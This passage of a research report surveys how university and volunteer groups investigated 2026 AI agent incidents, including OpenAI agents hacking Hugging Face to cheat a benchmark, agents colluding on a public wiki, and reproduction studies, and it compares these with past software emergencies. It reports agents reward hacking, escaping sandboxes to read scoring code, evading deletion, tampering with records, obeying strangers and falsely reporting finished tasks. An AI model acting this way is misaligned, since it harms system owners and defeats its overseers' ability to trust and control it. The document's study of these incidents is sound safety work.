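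A serious flaw in PHP, the language that runs WordPress and many other websites, shows why some maintainers still want embargoes. The security company Wiz found it with the help of AI on 19 August 2026, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that an attacker could use it to run commands on WordPress and Drupal sites without logging in. Immediate publication would have exposed those sites to attack before anyone had a fix. Wiz reported the flaw privately on 24 August, and PHP released the fix on 21 October. But the PHP team did not acknowledge the report or begin work on a coordinated fix until 21 September, nearly halfway through the 58 days between the report and the release.

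## How do university and volunteer groups start work after an incident, and what slows them?

In 2026, open-source maintainers had more reports than they could read, but academics and volunteers who wanted to study an AI incident had too little information, because companies held the logs, the transcripts and often the models. Some were involved from the beginning because the agents had been attacking or misusing their work. Others started by searching the public internet for traces the agents had left, or by rebuilding the events on their own machines.

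### The authors of the benchmark

Willison notes that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions created ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on when they attacked Hugging Face. The researchers published it two months before the attack and had no part in OpenAI's July test. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), it contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system.

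Journalists still asked the authors for an explanation. Jingxuan He of Berkeley, one of the authors, gave Bloomberg an interview, which The Star published on 30 July as *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), nine days after OpenAI admitted its part. Jingxuan He said that models had cheated on the benchmark before, but only inside the test environment and the files that came with it. The authors had expected models to look for shortcuts and had designed a mechanism to detect them.

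That mechanism may have contributed to the attack. The outside investigators at OpenAI later found that the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected that the scorer might disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. If this was the mechanism that Jingxuan He described, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI was not using. The paper's authors could hardly have foreseen this, but benchmark designers now have a reason to consider what a model will infer from a published description of how they catch cheating.

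Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the machine on Modal's platform from which the agents launched their attack had a connection to CyberGym, the group's earlier benchmark. Jingxuan He told Bloomberg that many copies of CyberGym exist and that he did not know who had set up this one. Academics who release a benchmark usually have no list of its users, so after an incident they can publish a general warning but cannot contact the people whose copies are at risk.

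In the interview, Jingxuan He called for more secure testing software and for tests that account for models leaving their intended route. He also wanted developers to use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has certain properties, to guarantee that an AI cannot attack their software. That would take years for most existing programs. Correcting the benchmark's impossible tasks would take less work, but the investigators did not publish their estimate of how many there were until four weeks after the interview.

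The authors also helped outsiders trying to understand the incident. They shared the prompt they use in the benchmark with the blogger abstatisticalconsulting, who acknowledged writing *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quickly. In a companion piece for the newsletter of Epoch, a group that tracks AI progress, the blogger argued that the attack required no more hacking ability than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already publicly known to have.

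### The repair of LAION-5B

An older case gives a better idea of how long academics and nonprofits need to repair a shared resource. LAION-5B is a list of billions of links to web images, with captions, that developers have used to train image generators. LAION, the nonprofit that published it, does not store the images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

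Thiel had to find this material without looking at it. According to a press report kept in the AI Incident Database, he began with links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe for work and submitted them to PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images maintained by child-protection organisations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such images, confirmed matches where it could. Thiel identified at least 2,000 suspected entries. The researchers reported the addresses to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart so that the images would be taken down, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

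LAION took all its datasets offline in response, calling this a temporary precaution. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required such data to be deleted immediately. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, and it invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters.

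The repair took eight months. On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset (LAION, 2024). The Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and the Stanford group supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints, and LAION removed everything that matched, which 404 Media put at 2,236 links. According to The Decoder, that figure is an upper limit on how many of the links may lead to abuse images. The new dataset has 5.5 billion entries, so LAION removed roughly one link for every 2.5 million it kept.

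A computer can compare lists of this size quickly, so most of the eight months probably went into agreeing who could share which lists and deciding what else to check before publishing again, though LAION has not given a breakdown. Very few organisations are allowed to handle this material, so more volunteers could not have sped up the work much. The method also finds only images that are already on a list, and LAION claims only to have removed links to suspected material known to its partners.

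By the time LAION cleaned LAION-5B, other groups had already downloaded it and made their own versions, which the cleanup did not change. These groups can compare their versions with the new release and delete whatever LAION removed, but nobody can make them do it. Thiel praised the improvements and then called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Berkeley's researchers had a similar problem with CyberGym two years later because they could not correct copies that other people ran.

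### Volunteers who searched for traces

On 4 September 2026, nine days after the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack, independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE Wiki, an almost abandoned German site for software developers. The agents were supposed to answer timed questions by reading the web, but they had found a way to write to it too, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

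The four researchers started without a tip. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, they searched the internet for signs that agents were communicating through public websites. They attributed the posts they found to OpenAI because about half of the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher" and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Neither clue is conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name or rent a server from Microsoft. OpenAI complained that it had no chance to examine the report before publication. A day later it acknowledged that its agents had written to several websites, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*. People familiar with the matter said the company had known about the wiki for weeks.

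The wiki's administrator had dealt with the agents alone in June. He thought the posts were spam and deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. They noticed that he was deleting pages alphabetically and began to choose page names starting with "ZZZ". Like the maintainer of myNetwork, he had no way of knowing whose agents they were. The activity stopped suddenly on 22 June, and the researchers think OpenAI had discovered it the day before.

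The four researchers removed personal information from their data, published it with their conclusions, and asked others to write their own analyses. Willison made the data available as a searchable database the same day (*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who later traced the May probing of Hugging Face, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours he was posting the addresses of sites the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Swarmchasers, a group he belonged to on the chat service Discord, had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September.

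Swarmchasers fits the disaster researchers' idea of an emergent group much better than the three investigators at OpenAI do. It formed without a plan, people could come and go, and hardly anyone had done this kind of work before. Nobody controlled what they published. Reuters counted at least ten further sites, and Fortune (2026) credited newly found sites to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers for which Kitts had worked as a contractor. These counts probably overlap, and the evidence for an individual site can be weak. The agents' writing style is a good reason to look at a site more closely, but OpenAI would have to check its own records to confirm that its agents were there.

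Finding a site also does not mean that its owner hears about it. The list included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish technology workers, and a site about text-editing software. Reuters wrote to the owners of these sites, and none replied.

A second group began work on 11 September, when three employees of the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found shortened web links containing pieces of code from the attack on Hugging Face. They and five others, including staff of the AI safety groups Palisade Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, spent two weeks collecting such links and writing programs to decode them. They recovered more than 80,000 fragments of the attack and published the results on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how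 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

Much of this work duplicated what Hugging Face had already done. The company confirmed that the fragments matched its own evidence and that in July it had revoked the credentials they contained. But it had not known about this collection of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months. The volunteers also made new details public, including that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal chat for information about their test.

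Both volunteer groups had to decide whom to tell first. The Swarm traces team informed Hugging Face four days before publication and OpenAI one day before. At Hugging Face's request, it removed user names, details of the company's systems and all credentials. The wiki researchers gave OpenAI no preview. Their caution is understandable, because OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki and a preview would have given it time to prepare its own version. But this also meant OpenAI could not point out mistakes before thousands of people had read the report. Hugging Face, as the victim, had a stronger claim to early notice, because careless publication could have exposed it to a second attack.

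### Twenty researchers and six agents

Academics can also put together a large study quickly if they supply the agents themselves. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks in early 2026 to make a group of agents misbehave. The paper has 38 authors from Northeastern University and eleven other institutions, plus several independent researchers. The team was worried by how fast people were adopting programs like OpenClaw, which ran the agent MJ Rathbun. No single incident prompted the study, so it does not quite count as a rapid collaboration. The team was still running the experiment on 10 February, the day before MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, and the paper appeared before the end of the month.

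They set up six agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine with its own memory. The agents had email accounts and talked to people and each other on Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Many of the other participants, who had no such authority, tried to get the agents to obey them by impersonating someone, applying pressure or hiding instructions in documents.

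They often succeeded. The authors describe eleven cases in which agents followed orders from strangers, gave away sensitive information, used up computing resources in endless loops or spread damaging claims about people to other agents. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The authors also list failed attempts, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email.

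This kind of study can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the researchers improvised their attacks and did not repeat them under fixed conditions. Four of the agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while the other two used Claude Opus 4.6 on another, so differences between the models may come from who tested them. The software also kept breaking. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely did anything for long unless a human told them to. The results therefore provide little evidence about swarms like the one in July, which worked for days without human direction.

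The full record of the Discord conversations is public, so other researchers can check the paper's interpretation of each case. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the report on Hugging Face against the transcripts behind it.

### Reproducing the Hugging Face attack

Researchers without access to the original transcripts can try to make other models behave the same way. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) published the most direct attempt, *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, in September. They divided the incident into four steps, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference. An agent leaves files on a shared service where it should not, then asks other agents for help. Another agent shares a solution, and an agent uses it to reach an outside system. The researchers built a small simulated environment for each step, gave agents an impossible task, and ran them 64 times. They used nine publicly available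 models, but not every model for every step.

The first and last steps were easy to reproduce. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face had used for its investigation, tried to misuse the shared service in all 64 runs of the first step and left files behind in seven of them. Its output included doubts about hacking in only two runs, and it continued in both. In 47 runs, however, the output included concerns that inventing the missing data would be dishonest.

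Agents asked for help much less often. The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the agent had been trained to collaborate with other agents when helpful, and requests for help became far more common. The investigators at OpenAI had to leave open whether training agents to collaborate had made them so ready to join the message board, and this result makes that explanation more believable. But Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that telling a model it has had such training is a crude substitute for training it.

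Their environments were also much simpler than OpenAI's, and with fewer things to try, an agent may have been more likely to find the forbidden route. They simulated the other agents with prepared notes, and found that the results of the second step depended heavily on what the notes contained. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the real agents saw at that point. Many agents suspected they were in a test, but so did many of the real ones.

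During the experiment, some agents exploited a flaw in the commercial service that isolated them from the outside world to download the experiment's source code. They read how the researchers would score them and adjusted their behaviour to match. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs from their results and do not report any harm. Still, a team that hurries to reproduce a dangerous incident may create another one, and a university group is unlikely to have better containment than OpenAI had.

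The researchers next asked whether testers could have found these behaviours in advance. They gave an AI agent a general description of each step and let it invent scenarios to provoke the behaviour in another model. It eventually succeeded with all four, but the request for help took far more attempts. When another agent reviewed each round of attempts and suggested new ideas, the computing power needed for that step fell by a factor of 2.2. This is encouraging for testers who know what they are looking for, but the descriptions came from an incident that had already happened, and the researchers say that standard safety tests do not cover most of these behaviours.

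Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, took a broader approach in November. They treat each incident report as a claim that some hazard caused the harm, and test the claim with two nearly identical simulations. Their main example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. In one simulation, the software tests that the agent runs use the live database. In the other, they use a temporary copy, and everything else is the same. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

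τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it.

The team, from Texas A&M University, built 108 such pairs from 96 incidents, including one for the first step of the Hugging Face attack. It reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of them. Across all the pairs, five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of runs without it. In 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agents had done what somebody asked but missed an ordinary danger.

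The matched comparison is clearly better than a single reconstruction, which cannot separate the effect of the suspected cause from that of everything else in the simulation. It still cannot prove what happened in the original case, because the researchers did not have the companies' logs and filled in missing details with neutral assumptions. They also used AI agents to build and review the simulations. In a trial, the review rejected all eight faulty simulations but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

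Several other groups wrote about the Hugging Face attack without reproducing it. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) divides the events into five stages, from taking a shortcut to avoiding detection, and simulates them with random draws. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the mathematics of large crowds whose members react to each other's average behaviour. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares incidents at three companies, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) contrasts the explanations that Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI have given for the agents' motives. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) draws a more optimistic idea from the attack and describes an experiment to see what similar agents would achieve if deliberately set to work on a useful problem.

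| Work | Published in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | September | 42–71 | Reproduction in four steps |
| *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* | September | 42–71 | Simulation with random draws |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | September | 42–71 | New experiment with useful work |
| *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* | October | 72–102 | Mathematical model |
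| *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* | October | 72–102 | Comparison of incidents |
| Wang and colleagues | November | 103–132 | Paired simulations of 96 incidents |
| *Deviant Machines* | November | 103–132 | Analysis of public accounts |

Most of these seven papers describe the same events from the same few public reports, so they should not all be counted as independent confirmations. Errors can also spread this way. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* gives 7 per cent as the success rate of agents that tried to falsify their own records, but in the investigators' report that figure is the share of transcripts in which they detected tampering. Some duplication would still be useful for the two experimental studies, which test whether other models would do the same thing in similar circumstances, because several teams could check the answer separately.

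### What an incident database can verify

Researchers who want to compare an incident with earlier ones often start with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that depends largely on volunteers. People submit links to news stories and other published reports, and editors group those about the same event under one numbered entry. Its material on LAION-5B, for example, includes both a press article about Thiel's findings and LAION's statement in response. But the editors cannot inspect a company's logs or rerun its model, so an entry is only as reliable as the reports in it.

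Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web and collected 253 incident records. They compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own analysis or a victim's account. They confirmed 168 records and had to correct 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. One of those two was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

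The figures come from the team's own collection, so they do not measure the AI Incident Database's error rate. They suggest that most widely reported incidents are real, but that many of the reported details are wrong. Such reports are accurate enough for finding similar cases, but not for establishing why an agent misbehaved.

### Access, legal risk and money

Lack of access limited nearly all of this work. The wiki researchers could read what the agents had posted but not the reasoning behind it, which they expect would reveal much more about the agents' motives. METR and Redwood Research could read such reasoning in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had invited them in. Slocum and colleagues had trouble even with models that anyone can pay to use, because safety filters like those that had blocked Hugging Face in July kept them from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models consistently.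 They had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the real attack, out of the last two steps.

Researchers also have to worry about breaking a company's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to make a model misbehave. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith testing, under which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. In a 2025 paper, Longpre and other colleagues also proposed a standard form for third parties to report flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it concerns.

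A safe harbour would make it less risky to attempt a reproduction, but it would not have solved Slocum and colleagues' problem by itself, because an automatic filter blocks requests even from researchers the company has promised to leave alone. They would have needed an exemption like the one OpenAI gave the investigators on its premises. The volunteers who searched the web had a different legal problem. They had come into possession of stolen credentials and private data that belonged to Hugging Face, and a promise from OpenAI would not have covered that. They had to rely on Hugging Face's goodwill, which they kept by telling it early and redacting what it asked them to. A central body for flaw reports could have helped them, since they had to work out for themselves whom to notify about dozens of websites.

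Computing costs rule out some projects and hardly affect others. Wang and colleagues built their simulations for $3.28 each, or about $350 for all 108, and estimate that a developer could rerun them on a new model for between 54 cents and $47. Berkeley's researchers used more than $40,000 in credits and 1,000 hours on specialised AI chips to evaluate models for *CyberGym* (2025), and the investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 in credits. A university group can therefore afford to test a specific explanation in a small simulation, but would need a sponsor to search a large body of transcripts or provoke a rare behaviour thousands of times.

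Funding that arrives late is of limited use after an incident, because by then other people may have removed the evidence or answered the question. As far as is known, the quickest groups started without a new grant. The Parse employees had programming skills and a reason to be curious, and Wiedermann-Moeller needed only an AI agent and someone else's data. Slocum and colleagues had support from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the US Army Research Laboratory, and published within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. They do not say whether they already had the money or applied for it after the attack. A group that has to write a proposal first needs a funder that decides in days, as Fast Grants did for scientists during the pandemic.

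## What did earlier software emergencies leave behind?

Most of the people who responded to earlier software emergencies also started without a new grant. Five of those emergencies are useful comparisons. Two were worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Two came from accidental flaws in widely used open-source code, and one came from deliberate sabotage of such code. The responders organised themselves in similar ways, but what they left behind varied widely.

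| Emergency | Who joined | How they communicated | How long it took | What remained a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | University programmers and administrators | Email, newsgroups, telephone | Two days to the final patches | CERT, a permanent response centre |
| Conficker (2008) | Security companies, domain registries, academics | Private mailing lists, conference calls | Over a year, with no agreed end | The group itself, and millions of infected computers |
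| Heartbleed (2014) | OpenSSL's developers, then large technology companies | Private reports, then a public notice | Days to the fix | A fund for neglected projects |
| Log4Shell (2021) | Volunteer maintainers, companies, governments | Social media, chat channels, public lists | 16 days to the first fix, months to install it | A review board, and many unpatched systems |
| XZ Utils (2024) | One engineer, then Linux distributors | Private warnings, then a public mailing list | Days after the discovery | The project, under its original maintainer |

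### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris began to spread through the early internet, which had just over 60,000 computers. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but it infected the same machines so many times that some stopped working. Spafford, who took part in the response at Purdue University, reconstructed it almost hour by hour in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), mainly from emails and public postings.

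Staff at the University of California, Berkeley noticed the worm soon after 10 p.m. By 5.54 the next morning, Keith Bostic had sent out a patch for sendmail, a mail program that was one of the worm's ways in, but many administrators did not hear about it for hours. The defenders relied on the same network that the worm was clogging, and some sites had disconnected from it to protect themselves. Spafford could not read Bostic's message at first because the worm had overloaded Purdue's machines, a problem he mistook for a hardware fault. At 3.34 a.m., a Harvard programmer whom Morris had telephoned posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. It took well over 24 hours to get through.

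These delays led people to repeat each other's work. At 8.07 a.m. on 3 November, a programmer at Berkeley worked out how the worm also got in through finger, a service for looking up other users. His colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue made the same discovery at 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. An hour later, someone at MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley, but again nobody published the finding. At 7.37 p.m., a description from the University of Rochester finally reached the mailing list Spafford had started.

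Network problems did not cause all of the delay. Purdue found that afternoon that the worm was reinfecting machines that had the sendmail patch. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough by itself, but they had not told everyone else.

On 8 November, about 50 people met officials of the National Computer Security Center to review the response. They concluded that the worm was stopped so quickly almost entirely because of personal contacts among Unix programmers. They recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody had set one up by 29 November, when an intruder broke into a computer on a military network. Officials cut the network's links to the civilian research network, and two days of confusion and rumour followed. This second emergency persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to found the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)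 at Carnegie Mellon University.

Spafford doubted that CERT would be enough, because it was responsible for only two of the networks that made up the internet. But it survived as the CERT Coordination Center, which in 2020 developed VINCE, a system that lets people who find a software flaw coordinate with the software's makers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Akrites is building its own platform on VINCE.

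### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and took over Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could control millions of computers by registering one of these addresses. Researchers who had decoded the calculation could produce the same list in advance and register the addresses first.

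The security company FireEye had recently tried this against Srizbi, another network of hijacked computers. It kept the attackers out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could not afford to continue. Conficker's opponents avoided this problem because ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, agreed to waive its fees, and most companies that register addresses also charged nothing.

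The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how the response to Conficker worked. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the report, which draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Core members also reviewed the draft, so it largely reflects their view, though more than one asked the researchers not to gloss over the failures.

Large-scale coordination against Conficker began in late January 2009, on a small mailing list whose members nearly all knew each other already. In early February, many of the main participants met in Atlanta at a conference on the security of the internet's address system. By 12 February, when they announced the group, they had registered all of Conficker's addresses for the next ten days. They had no contract and no legal authority over each other. Companies that normally competed agreed to share data about infected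 machines, and kept that data at the Georgia Institute of Technology because they considered it neutral.

Conficker's author responded with a new version. Starting on 1 April, it would choose from a daily list of 50,000 addresses spread across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the people who ran those domains to help. Most did, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

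The same reliance on personal contacts kept useful people out. One researcher joined more than a month late because, he said, "nobody invited us". The American government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, did not get onto the mailing list until mid-March. The list eventually grew to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Members split into smaller groups for tasks such as analysing the code and registering addresses. Nearly everyone approved of this, but some leaders then lost track of the overall effort.

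Most members also had full-time jobs elsewhere and little time to check each other's work. In March they failed to register two addresses (three, according to another passage in the report), and the author used the gap to upgrade some of the infected machines. A few members thought two or three paid staff might have prevented the mistake.

The Conficker Working Group achieved its main aim of keeping Conficker's author from using the infected computers for a major attack, but it failed to clean them. At least five million were still infected when The Rendon Group did its interviews. Many owners never installed updates, and others ran pirated copies of Windows that could not receive the patch. An undated page in Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, reports daily signs of infection in more than 12,000 separately run networks.

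The Conficker Working Group had not planned for such a long campaign. One member said they never began a decoding task that would have taken six months, because they did not expect to be working together that long. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) covers a containment period of nearly a year, and the group was still blocking addresses after that. Some members burned out. One thought that Zeus, a different piece of malware, had spread so widely because everybody was busy with Conficker. Rapid collaborations can draw experts away from other problems, which is easy to overlook because the harm falls on people outside the collaboration.

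### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the shortage of maintainers

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. When it became public in April 2014, many companies learned how few people maintained the software that protected their traffic. Later that month the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies paid for work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects. This was unusual because companies that had used the code for free kept contributing after the flaw was fixed. OpenSSF took over the initiative's work in 2020.

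But paying for some projects did not solve the problem for the rest. Log4j is a free tool that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a feature from an outside contributor in July 2013, less than a year before Heartbleed was disclosed. The feature contained the flaw later called Log4Shell, which let an attacker take control of a computer by getting it to record a specially written message. Nobody reported the flaw until 24 November 2021, when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project.

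The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the official American account. Apache decided that an embargo was impractical because so many organisations used Log4j, and its developers worked on the fix in public. On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and Apache brought the official release forward to the next day. The Board suspected that somebody had discovered the flaw by studying the trial version of the fix, but could not confirm this. If so, it was an early case of the problem that Madhavapeddy suspected with cohttp in 2026.

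The publicity around this one flaw then made the maintainers' job harder. Other researchers examined the same code and reported four more flaws by 28 December. The maintainers had to release three more versions over the holidays, and organisations that had just finished updating had to start again. AI tools caused a similar but larger surge of reports in 2026.

Users of Log4j also had trouble finding it, because it was often buried inside other products and nobody had a list of them. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened chat channels for companies and officials and published a list of affected products that outside researchers could add to. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which is about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board found that one reviewer with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers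 had no access to one.

The Board recommended more investment in open-source security and a trial of paid maintenance for software that critical services depend on. This was eight years after the Core Infrastructure Initiative began, which suggests that the earlier money had not been enough. The Board also expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Board was new and brought together officials and industry experts to review serious incidents, which makes it one of the closer precedents for the federal investigators that Arnold and Llerena wanted after the Hugging Face attack. It questioned or requested information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals within 90 days, but it had to rely on voluntary answers. The company that had posted on WeChat did not reply, and the Chinese government would not say whether it had punished Alibaba for reporting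 the flaw to Apache. American companies were more forthcoming, and the Board said this was because it was not a regulator and did not assign blame.

In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), the Board called the Log4j inquiry "a successful proof of concept". It was judging its own work, though the inquiry did establish facts that had not been public. The Board later investigated other incidents, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025.

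### XZ Utils

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins to a test system were using so much processing power. He traced the problem to XZ Utils, a set of open-source file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Somebody had hidden a backdoor in the two latest releases, and it could give an attacker access to other people's machines.

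Freund could not report the flaw privately to the project, as is customary, because one of its maintainers appeared to have planted it. He first thought the problem affected only Debian, the version of Linux he was using, so he wrote to its security team. He then warned a private mailing list where Linux distributors prepare for flaws before they become public. On 29 March he published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Others had helped him improve the wording, and later that day he apologised for the timing, just before a holiday weekend.

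Publication quickly brought in more people. About three hours later, Ivan Delalande (2024) replied on the mailing list that Linux kernel changes involving the same person needed extra scrutiny. By the next day, GitHub had disabled the project's page, which broke the links to the evidence in Freund's message. Alexander Patrakov (2024) posted new links to a surviving copy. GitHub had a good reason to stop people downloading the code, but doing so also made it harder for volunteers to study the attack. AISI and GitHub faced a similar conflict in 2026 when they removed the traces of AISI's agents.

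The XZ Utils backdoor had taken more than two years to prepare. Lasse Collin had long maintained the software largely alone. In 2022, several accounts that were probably part of the plan complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and that mental health problems limited what he could do. He eventually gave more authority to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, whose account later added the backdoor.

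The agent that attacked myNetwork used similar methods, including a second account and private pressure on the maintainer, but needed only a day and a half. Freund and Demir were both doing something else when they noticed the danger. Collin removed the backdoor and continued to maintain the project.

### Did everyone get together and then move on?

Robinson's complaint that people moved on after each famous flaw covered Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils, but not the two worms.

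Robinson's view does not fit the response to the Morris worm, since CERT, which was founded because of the worm, was still supplying the tools for new efforts almost four decades later. It fits programming habits better. Spafford predicted in his original report that programmers would keep using the unsafe functions that had let the worm in, and that new flaws would appear as memories faded. He titled a later paper about the worm *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

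The Conficker group hardly fits this pattern, because its members neither finished the repair nor moved on. They discussed taking on other malware but decided against it. This kept them focused on a threat they understood, but it meant the next group had to organise itself again. That group could still copy their methods and call on many of the same people.

Heartbleed fits less well than Robinson suggests, because the fund it inspired developed into OpenSSF, where he works. However, he told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenSSF had dreamed of something like Akrites five years earlier and that "it wasn't a priority". That was around the time of Log4Shell, and it took the flood of reports in 2026 to give the idea enough support.

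Log4Shell supports the complaint better. Many organisations had still not fully updated their systems when the Board reported in July 2022, and the Board later lost its members. Robinson was in some ways too generous, since people began to move on before they had fixed everything. XZ Utils also supports the complaint, at least where volunteers are concerned. Distributors dealt with the backdoor within days, but two years later the safety of myNetwork's users again depended on one maintainer and a stranger who happened to be looking.

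The organisations that lasted longest had regular work between emergencies and somebody to pay for it. CERT handled reports of flaws every day, and OpenSSF had member companies and a general mission. The Conficker group lasted while Conficker did, largely because its members donated their time. Akrites looks more like CERT, since it expects a constant supply of reports and requires its members to lend engineers. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though. The Review Board had official backing and plenty of incidents to study but still lost its members.

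### Where the comparison with AI incidents fails

In all five emergencies, investigators could examine the code responsible. Teams at MIT and Berkeley separately translated the Morris worm back into readable code and finished within four hours of each other. The Alibaba engineer sent Apache a demonstration of the attack and pointed to the faulty part of Log4j. Conficker's opponents could calculate months ahead which addresses it would contact. None of them needed permission from the software's author to check their findings.

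Most outsiders cannot do this with an AI company's closed model, and even the investigators OpenAI invited could not run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Rerunning a model may not settle the question either, because it can behave differently each time, as GLM-5.2 did in Slocum and colleagues' reproduction. Investigators may need many runs to tell whether a behaviour is rare or has disappeared.

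Repairing a model is also harder to verify. Apache's developers could change the faulty code and check that the demonstration no longer worked, though the later flaws show that this was not always enough. A developer who wants to stop a model from cheating usually has no single faulty line to correct. Further training may remove the behaviour from the situations the developer tests but leave it in others.

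AI incidents can be easier to stop, however. AISI could shut its agents down quickly because they were running on machines it controlled. Nobody could do that with Log4j, which was already inside products all over the world. An open-weight model is more like Log4j once people have downloaded it.

The older methods still work for the ordinary software flaws that agents exploit. OpenAI and JFrog used them on Artifactory, but could not use them to find out why the agents had looked for a way out.

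## What happened when alignment researchers organised for COVID-19?

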